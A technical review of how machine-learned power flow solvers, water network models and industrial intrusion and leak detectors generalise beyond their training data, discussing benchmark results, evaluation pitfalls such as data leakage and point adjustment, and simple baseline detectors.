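Cost error alone can be a misleading measure of a learned solver. In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) tested an open version of GridSFM released by Microsoft. After fine-tuning on 100 solved cases from a synthetic Texas grid, the model had a median cost error of only 0.44%. But the largest active power mismatch at any bus was 89 megawatts in the median case, and the model overloaded at least one line in 24% of cases. On a synthetic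 South Carolina grid, it overloaded lines in every case even after fine-tuning on 1,000 cases, with a median of 32 overloaded lines and a cost error of 1.1%.

Kemabonta and colleagues scored the voltages that the model itself predicted. In Bhan and colleagues' design, Newton's method calculates most of the voltages. If it converges, this removes the mismatches but not the overloads, because the predicted generator settings still determine the flows.

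### Removing, adding and lengthening lines

In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) took leading learned solvers that had been trained only on intact grids and tested them with one line removed. The mean squared error rose by a factor of 10 to 100 in most cases, so typical errors were about 3 to 10 times larger. Errors tended to be higher when the removed line was attached to a well-connected bus.

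Training on outages largely fixed this. When about one training case in ten had a line missing, the squared error of one model, PowerFlowNet, on unseen outages of a 14-bus grid fell from 1.47 to 0.08. Puech and colleagues later trained another model, GENCO, on the Texas grid with at most two components out of service, then tested it with up to 20 out. With one component out, its median relative mismatch was 2.85 times lower than that of the DC approximation, and with 20 out it was still 1.5 times lower.

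Jolotia and Pareek tested the models on altered lines, heavier load and unseen grids, including some conditions the developers had not tested, such as added lines. They took the true answers from Newton–Raphson for power flow and from an exact optimisation program for optimal power flow, and ran the DC approximation on the same cases as a baseline. They generated the cases with each model's own data generator so that other differences in the data would not affect the results.

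With the load held constant, removing between one and five lines raised the error of fine-tuned GENCO by up to 5.5 times on the 118-bus grid, and adding one line raised it by up to 20 times. GENCO still outperformed the DC approximation in all these cases. With more fine-tuning on the original grid, the error on the altered grid stopped falling after 10,000 solved cases, and after 250,000 it was still more than ten times the error on the original grid.

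LUMINA's error in generator outputs rose by up to 3.5 times after several lines were lost, and matched the DC approximation's after the most severe additions.

GridSFM's failure was harder to spot. When Jolotia and Pareek added a short line to the 2,000-bus grid at a heavily loaded point, the error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%, because cost depends on active power. But at the three nearest generator buses, the violation of reactive power limits rose from 23% to 482% of the generators' range. The new line changed how much reactive power the generators needed to supply to hold the predicted voltages. Real generators could not supply nearly that much, so the voltages would not hold.

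Lengthening lines weakened the connections without removing them. Fine-tuned GENCO became less accurate than the DC approximation as twelve lines grew longer, and its angle error was 16.3° at ten times their original length. LUMINA was five times more accurate than the DC approximation at the original lengths but 1.8 times worse at six times those lengths. GridSFM, whose inputs include the lines' properties, predicted generator outputs at least as accurately as the DC approximation at every length. However, when 20 lines of the 2,000-bus grid were eight times their original length, Newton's method converged in only 70% of cases when started from GridSFM's predictions.

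### Why adding a line is extrapolation

Suppose two parallel lines connect the same two buses, and each has a susceptance (a measure of how readily a line carries power) of 10. In the DC approximation, the flow between the buses is the total susceptance times the difference in their voltage angles. The total is 20 with both lines in service, 10 if one is lost, and 30 if a third identical line is added.

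| Lines in service | Total susceptance | Angle difference needed to carry 1 unit of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.033 |

Every weighted average of 10 and 20 lies between them, so training on the intact pair and its outages does not cover 30. A model that extended the straight line between the two training points to 30 would predict an angle difference of zero. Earlier results on how neural networks extrapolate make such errors plausible.

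Jolotia and Pareek extend this argument to a whole grid. Let B be the matrix of the DC approximation. For any set of voltage angles θ,

θᵀBθ = Σ b(θᵢ − θⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the lines and b is each line's susceptance. No term can be negative. Removing a line takes a term out, so the sum falls or stays the same. Adding a line makes the sum larger whenever its two ends have different angles. Now take any weighted average of the intact grid and its outages. Its sum can be no larger than the intact grid's, so it cannot equal the sum for a grid with an extra line. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull of the training cases, and the new grid always lies outside it.

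Lengthening falls between keeping a line and removing it. A line twice as long has half the susceptance, which is halfway to an outage. Doubling one line therefore stays within the hull of a training set that includes its outage. Doubling twelve at once is equivalent to six full outages, while GENCO's training cases had at most one line out. For m times the original length, the twelve lines stay inside the hull only if

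12(1 − 1/m) ≤ 1

which gives m ≤ 1.09. GENCO's training also varied each line's properties by up to 20%, but even a doubling is far beyond that.

A model has to extrapolate to cases outside the hull, but it doesn't necessarily fail on them. Cases with twenty simultaneous outages also lie outside the hull of cases with two, and GENCO's accuracy declined only gradually on them. The DC approximation handles the third line easily because it includes the rule relating susceptance to flow.

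By the same argument, developers might prepare a solver for a planned power line by generating training cases from a grid that already includes it. Today's grid would then be the case in which that line is out of service. This would not help with a line that nobody has planned yet.

### Heavier load

A grid can deliver only so much power before its voltages collapse. Consider a line without resistance that feeds a single load, where the load draws no reactive power and the voltage at the source is 1. If s is the load as a fraction of the maximum the line can deliver, the voltage at the load is

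v = √((1 + √(1 − s²)) / 2)

| Load, as a share of the maximum | Voltage at the load |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.71 |

The last tenth of the load lowers the voltage almost as much as the first nine tenths. A model trained on loads up to 50% of the maximum has data from only the nearly flat part of the curve. A straight line extended from there gives a voltage of 0.89 at the maximum load, but the true value is 0.71. Loads above the maximum have no solution.

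Jolotia and Pareek found this pattern on the 118-bus grid. The grid's maximum load was 2.45 to 3.43 times normal, depending on the case, while GENCO's training data went up to about 1.25 times normal. Fine-tuned GENCO followed the true voltage within its training range. At the maximum load, its errors in voltage and power were 100 to 1,000 times larger, because its predicted voltages fell much too slowly as load increased.

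On the 2,000-bus grid, exact optimal power flow had solutions up to a limit of 1.31 times the normal load. LUMINA's error was 2.5 times lower than that of the DC approximation at normal load, but 16 times higher at the limit. At 90% of the limit and above, an exact power flow calculation failed to converge when started from any of LUMINA's answers. GridSFM stayed more accurate than the DC approximation up to the limit. Jolotia and Pareek attribute much of this difference to training data, since LUMINA was trained on loads only up to 1.01 times normal and GridSFM on loads up to 1.20 times normal.

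GridSFM still gave answers beyond the limit, where no valid solution exists. At 10% above the limit, an exact power flow calculation failed to converge for 40% of these answers. The other 60% converged, but they violated reactive power limits by an average of 67% of the generators' range. An operator who checked only for convergence could accept an unusable plan.

Line overloads don't necessarily cause the same problem. Only 0.0071% of lines in GENCO's Texas data carried more than their rated power, yet GENCO's predictions for lines loaded at 100–110% of their rating were off by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The rating is a legal and thermal limit, and the power flow equations don't change when a line exceeds it, whereas approaching voltage collapse changes how strongly voltage responds to load.

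### Unseen grids

*PFΔ* (2025) is a benchmark of 859,800 solved power flow cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses. Its cases vary load, generator settings and topology at the same time, and some are close to the point where no solution exists. Puech and colleagues used it to test four learned solvers trained only on the 118-bus grid. One of them, GENCO, had a mean mismatch of 0.27 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit that combines active and reactive power) on that grid, 49 MVA on a 57-bus grid and 870 MVA on a 500-bus grid. The 500-bus mismatch was more than 3,000 times the 118-bus one. The other three solvers had even larger errors on both unseen grids.

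Training on a wider variety of grids has not yet removed this weakness. Puech and colleagues cut 100 subgrids out of ten larger grids and trained the model GENCO on 900,000 cases from them. Without fine-tuning, its mean mismatch on the 118-bus grid was 11.07 megawatts, compared with 2.30 megawatts for the DC approximation. Jolotia and Pareek found that GENCO was less accurate than the DC approximation on every grid they tested, including one from its training set.

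Jolotia and Pareek also asked whether a utility could tell in advance if its grid was similar enough to the training grids. They compared five properties of each unseen grid with those of the training grids: the number of buses, the ratio of resistance to reactance, the number of loops, the distance from the slack bus, and a measure of how strongly small changes in power affect the angles. On one grid that fell within LUMINA's training range on all five, LUMINA's error was 17 times that of the DC approximation, and exact power flow converged from only 22% of its answers. GridSFM stayed close to its usual accuracy on grids slightly outside its range, but had ten times the error of the DC approximation on the least similar grid.

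The five properties summarize a grid, but the solution θ = B⁻¹p depends on every connection in it. Two grids can have the same size and number of loops but send power along quite different routes. A utility therefore needs solved cases from its own grid to find out how well a model works there.

Training on detailed simulations of the right grid may not be enough to prepare a model for that grid's real operating data. Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on synthetic cases for Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network. On new synthetic cases, its mean mismatch was 1.1 megawatts, compared with 2.89 for the DC approximation. On real operating records from 2024, it performed poorly until they fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning on 15,000 records, almost a year of half-hourly data, reduced its mismatch to 3.36 megawatts, still slightly worse than the DC approximation's 2.90. A model trained only on those records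 had a mismatch of 21.1 megawatts, so the synthetic data did help.

This is an example of the simulation gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real system behave. Puech and colleagues had checked that most quantities varied about as widely in the synthetic data as in the real records, but that check doesn't show whether the same combinations of values occur in both.

Some transfer errors may come from how a grid is described rather than from its physics. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, described the same grid in different ways, for example by renumbering its buses or measuring angles from a different reference bus. A consistent solver should give the same answer once its results are converted back to the original description. Peng and Nair tried 13 such changes on 17 model configurations,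 including trained versions of GridSFM and LUMINA, and every configuration failed at least six. With a tolerance a thousand times looser, each still failed at least four.

GridSFM's answers changed when Peng and Nair renumbered the buses, partly because of an indexing bug and partly because the software picks some reference points by their position in the file. Renumbering did not change LUMINA's answers, but swapping the two ends of a line did. A utility's files may follow different conventions from the training files, so the utility could run this kind of test, which requires no exact solutions, before looking for deeper causes of errors.

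### Better training

An MIT study, *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, tested four ways to improve how well three learned solvers transfer from small grids to a 500-bus grid.

One remedy was to train the models to reduce the mismatch in the balance equations instead of copying an exact program's answers. This lowered the error of the two models that had learned only by copying, but it did not help CANOS-PF, whose original training already penalised mismatches. The method needs no solved cases, so it is easy to add new conditions to the training set.

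The largest reported gain came from multiplying each power line's properties by a random factor during training. PFΔ contains little variation in these properties, so a model can come to depend on the few values it has seen. The random scaling cut CANOS-PF's error on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% when the model trained on the 118-bus grid, and by 41.6% when it trained on three grids. PowerFlowNet also improved, but GraphConv, which receives no line properties, did not improve significantly.

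Training on three grids together worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone. Adding two random outages to each training case helped GraphConv but sometimes made the other two models worse, possibly because the researchers did not check that the altered grids were still connected or had a solution. These conclusions also held for the largest mismatch at any bus.

A 54.6% reduction is useful but small compared with the problem. In Puech and colleagues' PFΔ tests, CANOS-PF's mismatch was almost 600 times as large on the 500-bus grid as on the grid it was trained on.

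Jin and colleagues trained a neural network on 30-bus and 118-bus grids and tested it on a 57-bus grid. Adding the physical constraints to the training objective cut the violation score from 1.48 to 0.018, but reduced the error in the solution only from 5.63 to 5.23. A set of generator outputs can balance the grid and still be far from the cheapest set.

Fine-tuning on the target grid has worked better than any of these general remedies. Fine-tuning GENCO on 1,000 solved cases from the 118-bus grid reduced its mismatch from 11.07 to 1.93 megawatts, which was better than the DC approximation. Using 10,000 cases reduced the mismatch to 0.27 megawatts, compared with 0.92 for a model trained from scratch on the same cases. GridSFM adapted to a 10,000-bus grid with 100 solved cases and under 80 minutes on one graphics processor.

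For a utility that runs many studies on the same grid, this is a modest amount of work. The utility would have to repeat the tests, and perhaps the fine-tuning, after major construction, because GENCO's error increased greatly when the grid's lines changed, despite good results on the original grid.

### Using a learned answer to start an exact solver

A learned answer can also be the starting point for an exact program, a method called a warm start. A bad prediction then slows the program down instead of producing a wrong answer, because the program still has to satisfy the equations or report failure.

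Bhan and colleagues tested this on 100 cases from each of four grids. On the Texas grid, starting from the fine-tuned GridSFM's prediction cut the number of solver iterations by a median factor of 7.6. On the 10,000-bus grid, which was new to the model, the factor was 3.3 and all 100 cases converged. Without fine-tuning, none of those 100 cases converged, although the solver solved all of them from its standard starting point. On an unseen 6,470-bus grid, even the fine-tuned model gave no meaningful speed-up.

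Kemabonta and colleagues measured solving time and found smaller gains. Fine-tuned predictions made the exact program 1.55 times faster on the South Carolina grid and 1.12 times faster on the Texas grid, though the Texas gain was not statistically significant. Starting the program from the DC approximation instead made it 1.48 and 1.17 times faster, so the learned model added little. Without fine-tuning, the model's predictions made the South Carolina cases almost four times slower to solve.

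The two papers used different versions of GridSFM, different cases and different measures, so it is hard to say which result a utility should expect. The possible speedup also depends on the exact program. Even when Kemabonta and colleagues started it from the correct solution, it ran only 1.49 times faster on the South Carolina grid, because it still had to go through many of its usual steps.

Puech and colleagues suggest another division of labour, in which GENCO would calculate every case and an exact program would repeat those with large mismatches or signs of a violated limit. Calculating a mismatch takes little computing time and doesn't require the true answer, but choosing the threshold for a repeat is difficult. In the Texas test with ten components out of service, 97.7% of GENCO's mismatches were below 1 megawatt. On a 2,000-bus grid, the remaining 2.3% amounts to dozens of buses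 per case on average, so a strict threshold would send most cases to the exact program.

A mismatch is also less informative on a weak grid. In the DC approximation, an angle error of 0.1 radians across a line with a susceptance of 10 produces a mismatch of 1 unit. The same error across a line ten times longer produces a mismatch of only 0.1. Jolotia and Pareek found that as the lines on the 118-bus grid got longer, LUMINA's error in generator outputs grew but its mismatch stayed at 136 megawatts, so an operator watching the mismatch would have had no warning.

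### Water networks

Water engineers solve a similar problem. They know the demand at each junction and the pressure at each reservoir, and need the pressure everywhere else and the flow in every pipe. The flows into and out of each junction have to balance its demand. For a flow q from one end of a pipe to the other, the loss of pressure is

h₁ − h₂ = r q |q|^0.852, with r = 10.667 · l · d^−4.871 · c^−1.852

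where h is the pressure expressed as a height of water, l is the pipe's length, d its diameter and c a coefficient that is higher for smoother pipes. The standard simulator, EPANET, solves these equations accurately, but planners who compare many possible designs have to run it many times.

The equations are sharply nonlinear. Doubling the flow through a pipe multiplies the pressure loss by 3.6, and halving the diameter multiplies the resistance r by 29. A purely learned solver trained on only a narrow range of pipes would have to extrapolate both relations.

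*Scalable and Robust Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Water Distribution Systems* (Ashraf, Artelt and Hammer, 2025) describes a model that avoids much of this by learning only part of the solution. A graph neural network estimates the flows from the demands. A fixed algorithm then applies the equations above to calculate the pressures and a second set of flows, which go back into the neural network for the next round. Training penalises differences between the two sets of flows, and between the demands they imply and the true demands, so it needs no solved cases from EPANET.

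Ashraf and colleagues report that the model was more accurate than the previous leading learned solver and remained robust when demands and pipe diameters went outside the training range. There is good reason to expect this from the design, because the diameter enters through the exact formula for r and the neural network doesn't have to learn its effect. LUMINA, by contrast, receives no line properties at all. The water model was tested on new demands and pipe diameters, which is an easier test than transfer to another town's network.

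Built-in equations also depend on accurate data about the pipes. If corrosion has lowered a pipe's coefficient c to 20% below the value in the utility's records, its true resistance is 51% higher than the formula gives. EPANET and the learned solver would then give matching but wrong results, and the utility would need pressure readings from the real network to detect the error.

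## Detectors of attacks, faults and leaks

Engineers can check a learned solver against an exact power flow program, but they have no such reference for an attack detector, because no program can list everything an intruder might do to a water plant. Developers therefore test detectors on recorded attacks, and a detector's score can change greatly depending on how they split and count those records.

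### How detectors learn and how developers score them

Some developers train a detector to distinguish attacks from normal operation using labelled examples of both. Others train it on normal operation alone, usually to predict each sensor's reading from recent ones. This second kind of detector raises an alarm when the residual, the gap between the predicted and actual readings, exceeds a threshold. In principle it can catch an attack that nobody has recorded before. It also reacts to a stuck valve or a failing sensor, and to harmless changes in how the plant runs.

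*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) points out that labelled attack data from real plants is scarce because collecting it would disrupt the plant and might damage it. It also reports that proposed detectors need custom training at each site and hardly transfer between sites.

Let TP be the number of attack readings that a detector flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of normal readings it flags by mistake. The usual measures are

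precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged readings that come from real attacks, and recall is the share of attack readings that the detector catches. F1 is close to 1 only if both are. F1 is 0.64 when recall is 90% and precision is 50%.

### Two water testbeds

Much of the research on industrial detectors relies on two small working plants in Singapore. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) purifies water in six stages, including chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. Its dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers launched 36 attacks, according to *PhaseNet++* (2026). WADI (Water Distribution) can receive SWaT's treated water. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), the WADI dataset covers 14 days of normal operation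 and two days with attacks, recorded from 123 sensors and actuators, compared with SWaT's 51.

*Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* (Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers on detectors trained only on normal data from SWaT, WADI or a third testbed, HAI. SWaT appeared in 63 of the papers and WADI in 24.

The datasets contain few independent events, despite their many readings. SWaT's test period has about 450,000 readings but only 36 attacks. If those were a random sample of all possible attacks and a detector caught 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would be about 59% to 86%. WADI has only 15 attack segments, three of them deliberately faint, as *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes. Detecting one more or one fewer segment changes the detection rate by almost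 seven percentage points.

### The same attacks in training and test data

By 2022, published detectors trained on labelled attacks had reached detection rates above 99%. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested whether three published detectors could also detect attacks missing from their training data. They used a dataset from a gas pipeline testbed, with 274,628 network packets and 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one type or category at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on the attacks they had removed, a simple case of a group hold-out. For some attack types, detection fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

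The effect was largest when a whole category was missing from the training data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 97.8% of the packets carrying forged commands to change the controller's settings when it was trained on all seven categories, but only 2.2% when it was trained on the other six. Precision barely changed in any of the tests, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks.

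Two of the three detectors caught almost every packet in an attack category they had not trained on, probably because those packets, like other attacks in the training data, used command codes that never occur in normal traffic. Detection of other attacks depended on how plausible the forged data looked. In one group of attacks, the intruder reports random pressures. Two versions send absurd values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while another stays mostly within the normal range. None of the detectors reliably caught the plausible version without training on it, but a random forest trained on that version alone also caught many of the absurd values. Developers with few labelled attacks may therefore gain more from subtle examples than from obvious ones.

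Kus and colleagues concluded that the detectors had mostly learned the signatures of particular attacks instead of the pipeline's normal behaviour. Their evidence comes from three detectors and a testbed with one pressure sensor, one pump and one valve. They had wanted to test more detectors, but four other research groups provided no code, and when Kus and colleagues tried to rebuild those detectors, they could not reproduce the published results.

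### Random splits of time-ordered records

A single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical records. If developers split these at random between the training and test sets, the detector only has to recognise an attack that was partly in its training data. This is an example of data leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the model during training.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) measured how much the split between training and test data affects measured performance on public datasets of general computer network traffic. On CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used, a random forest had an F1 of 0.997 with a random 70/30 split. When Campos instead trained on all but one attack campaign and tested on the one left out, the best model had an F1 of 0.596.

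Leakage explains only part of this drop. CIC-IDS2017 contains mislabelled and wrongly divided traffic records, and on a corrected version the best model reached 0.949 under the same strict split. Some of the held-out campaigns also used attack tools that were absent from the training data, which made the test legitimately harder. On another dataset, UNSW-NB15, a random forest still distinguished attacks from normal traffic with a balanced accuracy of 99.3% (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on normal traffic). Its balanced accuracy fell to 38.2% when it had to name the type of attack.

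Campos also trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, which contains similar attacks on a different network. F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.78 across models, and from 0.27 to 0.46 when the training and test datasets were swapped. An operator could not have predicted these results from the 0.997.

Random splits also occur in industrial research. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues compared eleven detectors on SWaT in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) and reported F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.88. They split the data randomly for ten of the eleven, and acknowledge that this can put neighbouring moments into both the training and the test data.

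### Features that identify the dataset

A detector can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that accompanies attacks in one dataset but has little to do with attacks in general. Campos suspected one in the 2018 traffic data, where a model was surprisingly good at finding cross-site scripting, an attack hidden in the text of web requests. The dataset doesn't include that text, so the model may have learned a quirk in how the dataset's creators simulated the attack.

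In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (July 2026), Hakim, Uddin and Anich tested four detectors small enough to run on cheap industrial devices. They trained the detectors on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with 14 categories of attack, then tested them without further training on Gotham 2025, recorded from 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed. The table gives the F1 scores measured with each new network's natural share of attacks.

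| Model | Training network | Gotham | WUSTL-IIoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |

On WUSTL-IIoT, all four models had a lower F1 than a rule that flagged every record would have. Attacks made up 7.3% of the records, so that rule would score 0.136. The decision tree behaved much like it, flagging about 99% of normal traffic. On Gotham, where 10.6% of records were attacks, the same rule would score 0.192, and only the feed-forward and recurrent networks did better.

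The shortcut involved ports, the numbers in a message that indicate which service it is for. Earlier research had shown that a detector could do well on a popular benchmark by looking only at the destination port. To prevent this, Hakim and colleagues replaced the port numbers with four broad categories, one of which was "none". But in both models they examined, the five most influential inputs were still port categories, and these five accounted for 83% of the total influence in the decision tree. The tree's top input was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack records on the training network but only 0.42% on Gotham and 0.09% on WUSTL-IIoT.

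Removing ports may not be enough. Hakim and colleagues cite another 2026 study that excluded both ports and addresses and still found F1 losses of up to 30 percentage points between industrial datasets. Their own test was also limited because the detectors had to use a common set of 16 inputs for all three datasets, and four of those were missing from WUSTL-IIoT and had to be filled with zeros.

Labelled records from the new network helped some of the models. After retraining with 14,805 Gotham records added to its original training data, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but smaller samples didn't help it. The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records, then fell to 0.43 with 14,805. The feed-forward network improved only from 0.26 to 0.29, and the convolutional network did not improve. An operator therefore cannot assume that a few thousand local records will repair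 a detector. The comparison doesn't show which design adapts best, because the neural networks, unlike the tree, were trained further on the new records alone.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Ordinary F1 counts individual readings, so it can undervalue a useful detector. One detector from Wolsing and colleagues raises an alarm when a reading changes much faster than it did in training. It caught 25 of SWaT's 36 attacks, but its F1 was 0.01 because it flagged the sudden jumps and not the readings in the hours that followed.

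Many researchers therefore used point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. A sensible argument for this rule, made in *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022), is that it matters in a plant whether the detector catches the attack, not how many times the score crosses the threshold.

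Point adjustment can inflate scores because even random flags are likely to hit a long attack at least once. In 100,000 readings that include ten attacks of 1,000 readings each, a detector that flags 0.5% of readings at random would flag about 50 attack readings and 450 normal ones, for an F1 of about 0.01. But it would have a 99.3% chance of hitting any given attack at least once. After point adjustment, nearly all 10,000 attack readings would count as detected while the false alarms stayed at 450, raising F1 to about 0.97.

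This also happens with real data. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports an adjusted F1 of 0.9613 on WADI for a detector that assigned random scores and flagged only 0.17% of readings. After adjustment, this random detector beat the study's best real method on both WADI and SWaT. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) also showed that random scores could appear to match the leading methods. It found that an untrained model performed comparably to existing detectors even without point adjustment, so the scoring rule was not the only reason to doubt the detectors' reported performance.

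*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes stricter versions of the rule. One gives credit only if the alarm comes soon after the attack begins, and another requires the detector to flag a minimum share of the attack. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) tested the second version and several other replacements with random detectors on six benchmarks, which did not include SWaT or WADI. With one attempt, a random detector rarely came close to the best real one on any replacement measure. On affiliation-F1, however, the best of three random attempts reached 90% of the top real score on a quarter of the series in the main benchmark. Measures based on precision and recall were resistant to keeping the best of several attempts on nearly every benchmark. Readers of a detection paper therefore need to know how many runs were made to get the published score.

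### When attacks are rare

Even an honest test can give a misleading precision if it contains too many attacks, as the earlier example of label shift showed. Let π be the share of time windows that contain an attack, r the recall and f the share of normal windows that the detector flags. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A detector with a recall of 99% that flags 1% of normal windows would have a precision of 93% and an F1 of 0.96 on SWaT's test data, where about 12% of readings come from attacks. In a plant with one attack window in 10,000, only about one in 100 of the same detector's alarms would be real. With one-minute windows, operators would get about 14 false alarms a day and one real alarm a week, and few teams would keep investigating each alarm carefully.

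Hakim and colleagues measured how a decision tree's F1 score on the WUSTL-IIoT dataset changed with the share of attacks in the data. F1 was 0.530 on a sample with a much higher share of attacks than the natural one, and 0.134 with the natural share, although recall was 97.6% both times.

For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one normal window in 10,000. Requiring two flagged windows in a row would reach that rate if false alarms were independent, because 1% of 1% is one in 10,000. But false alarms tend to come in runs, because whatever causes them often lasts longer than a minute.

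### The cost of training on normal behaviour alone

Detectors trained only on normal behaviour avoid the problem that Kus and colleagues found, because they have no attack signatures to memorise. Twelve such detectors from the literature caught an average of 25 of SWaT's 36 attacks, according to Wolsing and colleagues. But these detectors depend on normal operation staying the same.

In August 2026, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured what happens when it changes. They applied a common score to the residuals of five detectors:

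e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals at one moment, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance over the normal training readings. The score gives more weight to deviations in quantities that are usually steady. Shi and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of those training readings. In SWaT's test period, four of the five detectors flagged 78–80% of normal readings, which would have meant alarms for about 19 hours of a normal day. The fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%.

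The random split that Ozbek and colleagues used for most of their detectors would largely hide this problem, because it mixes normal readings from the test period into the training data.

Three of the four detectors with frequent false alarms still ranked attacks fairly well, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal reading, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The three detectors' scores were still useful, but the old threshold no longer suited the plant.

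Recalculating μ and Σ from recent data can improve some detectors and worsen others. Shi and colleagues recalculated them hourly, pausing the updates when alarms were unusually frequent. This raised the AUC of three detectors by 0.20 to 0.34 on WADI, but lowered GeCo's AUC from 0.89 to 0.52 on SWaT. GeCo had no calibration problem, and updating during a long attack can make the detector treat the attack as normal.

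They therefore tried updating only when the typical score exceeded ten times its expected value, a check that requires no labels. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.75 without updates, 0.76 with updates everywhere and 0.81 with this rule. The rule used the whole recording, which a live system would not have. It also worked poorly on a set of short batch processes, where only 5 of the 17 updates it selected helped.

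Retraining is also risky because records that operators believe to be normal may include an undetected attack. When Ozbek and colleagues added attack readings equal to 1% of the normal training data, the F1 of LOF, a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours, fell from 0.88 to 0.40. Principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, started lower at 0.81 but never lost as much as 0.05, with up to 10% added. It also trained in 1.5 seconds, whereas the neural network that scored best with clean training data took over two minutes.

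Frequent false alarms also occur outside water plants. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on office and cloud computers. When users' ordinary activity kept changing, three of the detectors wrongly flagged over 23% of it. A correction reduced the false alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%, which would still be far too high where attacks are rare.

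### The case for simple detectors

Wolsing and colleagues asked whether industrial detectors need complex models. They built four detectors, each of which learns a lower and an upper limit for one property of every signal: its value, its rate of change, how long it stays constant, or how often each value occurs. Each detector takes the range it saw in training and extends it at both ends by half that range's width. If a tank's level stayed between 500 and 800 millimetres in training, the first detector raises an alarm below 350 or above 950.

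Together, the four simple detectors caught 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks. The complex detectors caught 25 on average, and the best of them caught 32. The limits on values alone caught 23. The four simple detectors together raised 23 false alarms, while a neural network that the researchers ran for comparison caught 26 attacks and raised 37 false alarms. On WADI, the simple detectors caught 64% of attacks and the three complex ones caught 14–57%. On HAI, which simulates power generation, the simple detectors caught 86% and the complex ones 4–70%. Some of the gap on HAI may be because other people's models are hard to tune for a new plant, but an operator would face the same difficulty.

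These detectors are also practical when conditions change. An alarm shows which signal crossed which limit, and an engineer who installs a taller tank can edit the limit. They are a demanding baseline, since a complex detector that cannot beat them gives an operator little benefit for its extra cost.

Wolsing and colleagues left out seven of SWaT's 51 signals because these no longer followed their training patterns during the test. This is common practice, but it makes the detectors look better than they would in use, where an operator would discover such signals only through false alarms. An intruder who knows the alarm limits can also stay within them. On a fourth dataset, which includes attacks such as network scans that do not disturb the physical process, the simple detectors caught only 22% of attacks, and the complex ones did no better.

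### Locating leaks

A leak lowers the pressure around it, but a water utility has pressure sensors at only a few junctions. According to the survey *Challenges, Methods, Data* (2024), the established way to find a leak is to simulate leaks at many locations and choose the location whose simulated pressures best match the sensor readings. To build a learned localiser, developers simulate many leaks in advance and train a model to predict a leak's location from the pressure readings.

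Ajoodani, Nazif and Ramazi (2026), in *Multiple Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks through Graph Neural Networks*, used a graph neural network to locate several simultaneous leaks. They used EPANET to model two water networks, one with 31 nodes and four sensors and the other with 92 nodes and eleven sensors. They changed the number, location and size of the leaks, and varied demand by up to 20%. The graph neural network was up to 12% more accurate than standard classifiers on the smaller water network and up to 20% more accurate on the larger one.

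The leak localiser was trained and tested on a random split of simulated cases, so every test case came from the same model of the pipe network as the training cases. This measures how well the localiser handles new combinations of leaks, but not how well it works when the network model is wrong. The mix of cases was also deliberately unrealistic. To give the localiser varied examples, the number of leaks was drawn at random from one up to the number of candidate nodes.

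Other tests are even narrower. *Data-driven Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks via Dictionary Learning* (2021) used a hypothetical network with 782 junctions but simulated leaks at only 30, and used the same 30 for training and testing. The test leaks differed from the training leaks only in size, and their sizes lay within the training range. By contrast, *Learning Dictionaries from Physical-Based Interpolation for Water Network Leak Localization* (2023) varied leak size, pipe properties, sensor precision and demand together, and noted that few of 54 earlier methods had done so.

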